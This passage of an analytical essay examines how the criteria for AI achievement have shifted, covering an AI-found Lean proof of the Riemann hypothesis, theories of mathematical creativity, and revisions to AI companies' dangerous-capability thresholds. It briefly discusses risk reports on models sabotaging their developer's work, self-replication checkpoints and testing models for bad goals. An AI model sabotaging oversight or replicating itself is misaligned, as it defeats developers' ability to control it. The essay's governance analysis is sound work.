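Tao uses Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to explain why the first version used to be enough. When people solved a hard problem, they usually also developed a technique, trained students and formed a community around it, so the number of problems solved was a usable proxy for everything mathematicians cared about. AI can raise that number without producing the rest. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem, partly because generative models are good at producing output that looks satisfactory and partly because AI companies profit from results they can advertise. There are already signs that these goals are separating. Noga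 Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

Each version of the goal is harder for a machine to satisfy than the one before, but the criterion did not move in response to AI. The first failure predates AI, and so do the later demands. As evidence, Tao quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether their work helps people understand mathematics. Tao is also asking what mathematicians should pursue, and nothing in his list reduces the credit due to a machine that solves a problem. A whole community's acceptance of a result is very weak evidence of the ability of whoever found it, human or not.

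On ability, he points to First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. This avoids what happened with problem 333. In the second batch, four AI systems attempted ten research-level problems, using models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026. Expert referees judged the solutions for correctness and writing. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

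The figure of seven counts every problem that at least one of the four systems solved, so no single system necessarily solved all seven. Someone had already solved each of the ten problems, which limits how hard they could be. Still, the organisers chose the problems and the standard beforehand, and they reported failures too. Tao complains that most public evidence about AI and mathematics has neither advantage, because companies announce their successes and seldom say how many attempts they made.

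### Seventeen million lines

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the interesting zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on a single line. His hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number $x$ above 1 had a probability of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this kind of estimate never grows much beyond the square root of the number we count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

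On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a more general version. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was a four-page announcement but no paper. Alpöge released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The code ran to 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary mathematical language existed, but it was 250,000 pages long and Alpöge considered it "slop" that he shouldn't inflict on anyone.

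Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a similar one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, answered all four a day after the release and certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs, written independently in different programming languages, had accepted it. Two of these programs came with formal proofs that they could not accept a false proof, which dealt with the worry that an AI might have found a flaw in Lean.

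This is the clearest case so far of a criterion that nobody changed after a machine met it. Buzzard wrote his questions down in advance, and other people could answer them without judging the quality of the work.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines an argument in three steps. First, advanced tools from number theory give an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Second, a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push those sums above the limit, so there are none. Third, the zeta function has a symmetry that matches every zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either. The last two steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the first.

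### Whether a proof must be understood

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof before anyone had read it. A few days later, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it therefore falls short of what mathematicians should want from a proof.

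De Toffoli and Duede argue that the purpose of a proof is to give each mathematician their own reason to believe a theorem. In principle, they can go through the proof themselves without trusting anybody. For this, a proof has to be intelligible, so that people can follow it, and shareable, so that they can pass its ideas on. Formal proofs can establish that a theorem is true without being either. De Toffoli and Duede add that mathematicians have widely regarded formal proofs as the gold standard, and that the large number of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to define a new ideal of proof.

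By their own account, this would be a revision, and it comes just as machines have met the old ideal, but the reasons for it are much older. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them, which no person could do by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians could not survey this proof as they could earlier ones. Thurston, in the 1994 essay that Tao quotes, thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought people also wanted to understand the proof.

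Critics made the same demand of the two mathematicians who used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. But mathematicians came to accept that theorem, and hardly anyone now calls it unproved. If they treat the Riemann hypothesis the same way, it has been proved since 20 November and will be understood later. De Toffoli and Duede's ideal, applied strictly, has the odd consequence that the argument would become a proof only gradually, as people learned to follow it, though none of its steps had changed.

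Their point about trust also has a good reply. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, rather than take Alpöge's word, he compiled all 175,187 files on his university's servers and ran the steps through two independent checkers, with no errors. He had to trust software, but a mathematician who uses the classification of finite simple groups has to trust well over 10,000 pages by many authors. De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians rely on one another outside their own fields, and that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

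Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the general hypothesis, written by a human for other humans. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The draft was the kind of text that De Toffoli and Duede want, but it could not settle whether the hypothesis was true.

Mathematicians disagree about what matters most in a proof. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, put reliability first, a month before the Riemann proof, because science depends on mathematics being right. He had good reason to, because after he proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, referees worked for years and could say only that they were 99 percent certain of the proof. He then led a project to produce a formal proof. The computer scientist Scott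 Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, agreed that a Lean certificate was strong evidence, but he expected mathematicians to be satisfied only when they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thought would probably take years.

Tao's position is stricter than Aaronson's. In August he proposed that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that mathematicians should view a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified". He had also warned that a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood might arrive soon. He proposed the rule three months before the Riemann proof, so he did not invent it to belittle that proof. The rule would also apply to a person who submitted a correct proof they couldn't explain.

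Cutts says that mathematicians are used to being both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two jobs. Astronomers often know that something is there years before they can explain it. They still count it as a discovery, and they keep looking for the explanation.

People are already working to explain this proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that an ordinary computer can check the short version in an hour or two. Jay explains that the original was so long because only 6.6 percent of it was the final argument. The rest built the tools, many of which were established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, although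 it rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute carefully specified what had to be proved, but it had no reason to consider who or what might prove it.

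### Four kinds of invention

All the problems so far came from people. Riemann and Erdős had decided what was worth asking, and the definitions were in place before a machine started. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that this leaves out most of what is creative in mathematics. He starts from Zahavy's claim that language models can't make the jump to new axioms, but thinks that in mathematics there are several different jumps. He describes four ways in which mathematicians have come up with new concepts:

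- Reflexive mathematics turns something mathematicians already do into an object of study. In 1936 Turing took the practice of a clerk who calculates by following rules and made it into a mathematical object, now called the Turing machine.
- Analogical mathematics borrows a structure from science. In the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy, a quantity from the physics of heat, to tell apart abstract systems that no known method could distinguish.
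- Problem-driven mathematics produces concepts as a by-product of solving a problem. Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations a formula with roots can solve, and his answer introduced groups, a new kind of object that reorganised algebra.
- Bridging connects two distant areas of mathematics.

Gangloff thinks that current systems recombine and search through moves they have learned. They can therefore do half of the third kind, finding an example or counterexample of a type the problem already specifies, and half of the fourth, noticing an existing connection between two areas. The other halves require a new kind of object. He argues that more computing power won't help, because a larger search still covers only the type of thing it is searching for. He acknowledges that he bases this on a pattern in AI's successes and has not proved it. Systems might become capable of analogical mathematics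 if they learn to experiment in simulated physical worlds.

He published this in August, when it fitted the evidence well. The unit distance disproof is a counterexample that connects geometry and number theory, as Erdős had begun to do when he built his grid from numbers of the form $a+bi$. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, have already used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Gangloff says that a new concept should turn out to be short and that people should reuse it, so this reuse is evidence against him. The evidence is weak, because Alon and colleagues list several earlier papers that had used growing number systems in neighbouring fields.

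The autumn results are harder to fit to this pattern. In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Hales's list of formal proofs calls the result a "forced blowup", a flow that breaks down while a force acts on it, so it is another example of a specified type. The linear programming algorithm can count as one too, although it comes with a proof about every input. The Riemann hypothesis is different, because there was no example to find. If the halves that Gangloff thinks AI can do are mostly searches for examples, a system built for them shouldn't have got this far.

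Gangloff's main claim survives for now. As far as the published outlines show, the Riemann proof combines advanced but existing tools, and Alpöge was guiding the work. But Gangloff writes that he loses his bet as soon as a system proposes a new category of object that its consequences later vindicate. He would lose if people studying the proof found a new kind of object in its first step, if that object came from Claude, and if it then led to progress on other problems. His criterion is weak because it sets no deadline. Nobody could have said in 1936 how much would follow from Turing's machine, so a sceptic can always ask for more time.

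Few human mathematicians would pass either, just as few physicists would have arrived at general relativity, so the taxonomy is more useful for guiding tests than for judging machines. Gangloff recommends that benchmarks report results for each kind of invention separately, and his scheme shows a gap in all the criteria that AI met in 2026. Bloom's ten problems, First Proof and the Clay Institute's list all state their questions in advance, which makes them fair and easy to check. It also means they can't test whether a machine would notice, as Turing did, that something people do every day is worth defining.

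## Company thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they changed

AI companies write down which abilities would make their models dangerous, but they also build the models, choose the tests and pay for whatever a positive result requires. They can therefore benefit when a test finds no dangerous ability, unlike the mathematicians who wrote down open problems, who gained nothing when machines failed to solve them.

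A safety framework is a developer's published account of what it will do if its models develop dangerous capabilities. Its core is a set of if-then commitments: if a model has a specified capability, the company will have specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

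Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. In a controlled trial, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with the model's help as people who had only the internet. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant's plan had critical failures. Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for it, according to its February *Risk Report* (2026).

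Here the threshold worked as intended, and the company acted before the evidence was conclusive. The safeguards were less reliable. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic treats an AI's ability to do AI research as dangerous in itself, because it could bring about every other dangerous ability before people can prepare for it. The company has rewritten its threshold for this ability several times. The table lists each version's condition and the newest model Anthropic was assessing around that time.

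| Version | Condition | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None for AI research; the nearest was early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help | Claude 2 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two conditions, as separate thresholds called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
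| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | Claude Opus 4 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Double the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the rate of progress in a way that AI plausibly caused and that seems likely to speed up further | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" |

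Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used for training, multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change this threshold.

Under version 1.0, a model that showed early signs of replicating itself would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which triggered only further testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the real threats were, and later decided that these abilities did not call for ASL-3. The change loosened the requirement for self-replication, while the new research threshold added a requirement.

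Version 2.0 also replaced Anthropic's commitment to specific evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. The company reasoned that fixed tests can miss new risks or give false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Both points are fair, but outsiders could no longer look up a score to see whether the company had kept its word.

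Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0 of its policy, and the new version relaxed two of the rules it had missed (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version extended the interval from three months to six. It had also not designed its tests in one area to guarantee a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, and the new version dropped that figure. Anthropic gave plausible reasons for both changes, saying that three months had forced teams to rush and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

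Version 2.1 split the research threshold in two without changing either condition. It also dropped a protection against late revision, Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic gave up this promise because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

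Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic weakened a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy but left the capability threshold unchanged. Version 2.2 changed only a footnote, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Earlier versions had made an exception only for insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threats ASL-3 was meant to address did not depend much on employees stealing the model.

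### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its entry-level researcher threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case, an argument that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

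Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. It kept only one threshold, the ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year", which was Anthropic's existing definition of AI R&D-5. This raised the lowest research threshold from doing a junior researcher's job to doubling the pace of progress.

The dates are consistent with Anthropic dropping the threshold because it was about to apply, but they don't prove that motive, and there is some evidence against it. On the day it announced its decision about Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports included much of the same material as an affirmative case, so dropping the threshold saved Anthropic little work on that model.

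Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified the change partly by admitting that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is not an admission that anyone acted on the incentive, but it explains why outsiders should want more than the company's word.

In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such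 studies finished.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It concluded that its uncertainty weakened the public case for action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

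### What replaced the commitment to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would stop if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

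In its place, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it says are not hard commitments. It keeps its existing ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do. It now recommends the stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Neither promise applies in the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless.

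The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception to apply whenever any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, and that Anthropic failed to correct people who took the pause to be binding.

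Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. After studying the new version they became more positive, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred honesty about that to a promise it would break. They considered the new Risk Reports a real gain, particularly because the reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use.

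Their defence of honesty is reasonable, but it justifies only part of the rewrite. Competition is a reason to change what a company does when a model reaches a threshold, but not to change the threshold itself. Anthropic could have kept AI R&D-4 as a threshold that required it to publish something.

### Judging models after the tests saturated

The February Risk Report had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic gave these results:

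- On one internal set of machine learning tasks, the model was at or near saturation on most of them.
- On a second set, based partly on smaller versions of Anthropic's own projects, it scored 0.613. Below 0.6, Anthropic would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher. The designer of the tests had chosen that figure by judgement.
- On a set of 45 hard software problems, it solved about 21 on average.
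- None of 16 technical staff thought that better tools would probably make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

A score above a rule-out line means only that the test is no longer evidence that the model can't do the job. Anthropic therefore relied on what its staff said the model lacked, such as the ability to manage a vague, week-long task without help, and judged the risk from automated research to be very low.

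METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). It cited the survey's small size, its framing, its coarse answer options, and a missing response that Anthropic had counted as a no. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff, their unanimous no would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations supported that conclusion and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field.

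Most of Anthropic's evidence concerned the comparison with a junior researcher, which version 3.0 had just dropped as a threshold. This evidence was still relevant, since a model that can't do a junior researcher's job can hardly replace the whole research staff. It was less relevant to the pace of progress, which the new threshold was about. Anthropic's best estimate, in which it had low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

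The tests were even less useful for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 7 April. The model beat top human performance on every task in the automated research suite, according to *Section 2*, an online summary. On a task to speed up language model training, it averaged a 52-fold speed-up, compared with 34-fold for Opus 4.6. Capabilities were also rising faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers, so it judged that the threshold was not met, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

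The decision now depended on who deserved the credit for an advance, which no test of the model can determine. Even Anthropic's staff might struggle to tell how much of an idea came from a colleague and how much from the model that colleague was using. The same difficulty arises in the dispute over AI-assisted inventions.

Outside evaluators were also relying less on tests. In September, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

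### What counts as doubling the pace

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy came out five days before the Mythos Preview card. Readers had noticed that the threshold in version 3.0 could mean either that AI doubled the rate at which capabilities improved or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning. It said on its website that the change did not significantly alter the substance, but the policy's changelog also lists "some substantive changes" to make the threshold fit what Anthropic had intended.

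The choice matters because doubling researchers' productivity is much easier than doubling the pace of AI progress. A researcher who works twice as fast still has to wait for experiments and computing power. In the February survey, the median estimate was that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity. Such self-reports are unreliable, but on the reading that Anthropic rejected, the threshold might already have been met. Anthropic was still justified in rejecting that reading, because the old wording referred to AI progress and earlier versions referred to effective scaling. The rejection would have clarified the threshold even if no model had been close to meeting it.

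A footnote in version 3.4 gives the arithmetic. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective scale grows by a factor of $9^2 = 81$.

In Version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only kept the pace of progress constant when it would otherwise have slowed. AI might be doing much of the research in that case, but Anthropic reasoned that the trend might just continue. The threshold is meant to catch the start of a process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and Anthropic admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

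The decision fits that purpose, but it narrowed the threshold, and a change in the baseline narrowed it further. Version 3.0 compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024. Under version 3.4, progress must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. This is probably a higher bar, because the fastest rate is at least as high as the average.

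Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In its August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. In the footnote's example, that factor gives a 76-fold yearly increase, while the threshold requires 81-fold. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

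METR also made its own estimate, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times and most of the acceleration probably due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a serious reason under a policy concerned with such acceleration.

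### The threshold is met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned public share sale to say that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reports. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are consistent because, under the policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one.

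Letting a forecast trigger the threshold makes it apply earlier, which is useful because the research behind faster progress is already done by the time test scores reveal it. In successive drafts, Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and then added that this had already happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

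The announcement counts against the view that Anthropic kept rewriting the threshold to avoid ever meeting it. But meeting it also now required much less of Anthropic. Under version 3.4, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models for bad goals and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. None of these steps requires it to stop development. It had already met one of the associated goals on 6 October, when it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its filters, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

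Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that AI development needs to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. He reports that the company has voluntarily begun working with evaluators embedded in its offices.

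### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the draft, OpenAI would rate models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

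The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept only the high and critical levels. It dropped persuasion, which it left to the company's other policies, and turned autonomy into a category for AI that improves itself. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had widened a similar exception in its own policy six months earlier.

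OpenAI raised its threshold for AI research considerably. In the draft, a model was high-risk if it could carry out open-ended, new machine learning tasks in the company's working code, such as adding a significant feature. Many coding agents could now meet that condition. In 2025 the condition became a model whose effect, relative to 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the critical level is to produce an advance the size of a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

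In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as high-risk in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had done the same with Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies applied safeguards even though tests could not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, because they put the burden of proof on showing that it was safe.

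Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" and uses regular tests to give warning before a model reaches one. Its first level for AI research gave the numerical example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. The February 2025 version replaced this with AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The vaguer wording could cover a smaller speedup, so the threshold may be lower, but it also leaves the company more room to decide. Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

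All three companies made their commitments depend partly on what competitors do. Each can cite the others as a reason to relax its own commitments, so the weakest framework matters more than the strongest.

### Thresholds that depend on the word "novel"

Several frameworks distinguish between helping someone make a known weapon and helping them develop a new one. As in creativity research, people then have to decide what counts as new, and compared with what.

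OpenAI's 2023 draft framework used novelty as a criterion at two levels. A model was high-risk if it could help an expert develop a "novel threat vector", and critical if the new threat was also highly dangerous. The 2025 version kept novelty as a criterion only at the critical level. Google DeepMind's first framework had a level for helping experts develop new biological threats, and the February 2025 version replaced it with one for helping people with few resources cause mass casualties. Under both revised frameworks, a model that helped an expert with something new but less dangerous would no longer reach a threshold for that reason alone.

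Anthropic moved the other way. Version 3.0 set separate thresholds for producing "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the second threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". That threshold now depends on whether a model can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could do without one of a small number of "world-leading specialists" (in the hundreds, according to a footnote). Anthropic now says little about what makes a weapon new.

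This resembles Gowers's proposal to measure a proof by how much help an expert would have needed to find it. It replaces a judgement about novelty, which would require knowing everything that had been tried before, with one about whose help the team would otherwise need. That is still difficult to judge. In February Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but it rated the risk as low "with substantial uncertainty", compared with very low for known weapons.

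The February Risk Report described weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current threshold covers weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than the pandemic's. The threshold therefore appears to have become easier to reach in terms of the harm required.

Another footnote sets the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's 2025 version similarly measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, each new model would look only slightly more helpful than the last, and the companies could pass the threshold in small steps without any single model crossing it.

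## When changing a criterion is justified

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, published 47 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) expected that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". People have mostly restricted the concept, for both thinking and creativity, and critics call this moving the goalposts. The critics are sometimes right, but people should change a test when they learn that it was a bad one.

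After AI systems had solved several neglected Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* turned 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 into a fixed test. Bloom picked them for their mathematical interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help and on a fixed budget.

The other revision was a remark at a social gathering, less than a week after news of the Riemann proof. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, reports that a fellow researcher said that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why nobody has heard of an AI posing a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis.

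| Kind of revision | Criterion | System | What replaced it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing an unusable test | The designer cannot explain the output (Lovelace test) | None had passed | Make something that meets stated constraints | No system could ever pass |
| Repairing an unusable test | Name ten unrelated nouns | GPT-4 and later models | The nouns must also relate to a given word | Random lists scored at least as well |
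| Raising the level | Write pieces like Bach's or Chopin's | EMI | Come up with a new style | EMI has no style of its own |
| Raising the level | Solve an open Erdős problem | GPT-5.2 and others | Solve problems chosen for difficulty | Many open problems were merely neglected |
| Raising the level | Give a formal proof | Claude | The proof must also be intelligible and shareable | Mathematicians need their own reasons to believe a theorem |
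| Raising the level | Do an entry-level researcher's job | Claude Opus 4.6, which came close | Double the pace of AI progress | Fixed levels had proved too ambiguous |
| Changing the field | Beat the best people at chess | Deep Blue | Beat them at Go | Go needs intuition |
| Changing the field | Prove a famous conjecture | Claude | Pose a question as important | No AI has ever done so |
| Moving to process or maker | Make original and effective things | Chatbots and image generators | Also have authenticity and intention | The old definition did not set people apart from AI |
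| Calling the task easy in hindsight | Beat everyone at chess | Deep Blue | None; chess no longer counts | Chess turned out not to require thought |

Changes that repair a faulty criterion are the easiest to defend, because anyone can demonstrate the fault without mentioning what machines have achieved. For example, nothing could pass the old Lovelace test, and a program that picked random words from a dictionary could pass the word test.

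Raising the level does no harm if the system keeps the credit for the level it has already reached. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats play like AlphaGo's as profound exploratory creativity within a space that people had provided. It then suggests that transformative creativity, Boden's most demanding kind, may be the mark of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AlphaGo keeps its credit because the higher level is a criterion for superintelligence. In *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence* (2024), the psychologist Robert Sternberg sets a similarly high bar for creativity itself. He calls generative AI "replicative" and doubts that it will come up with the "paradigm-breaking ideas" the world needs. That is a fair worry about climate change, but requiring such ideas for creativity would exclude nearly everybody.

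When people switch from judging the product to judging the process or the maker, they are often no longer arguing about the same thing. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) describes a 2011 proposal by Pease and colleagues to treat AI as creative if its work fools human observers, and calls the results encouraging. It also notes that sceptics look at the programmers and the algorithms, while supporters look at the output.

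### The case that revisions are defensive

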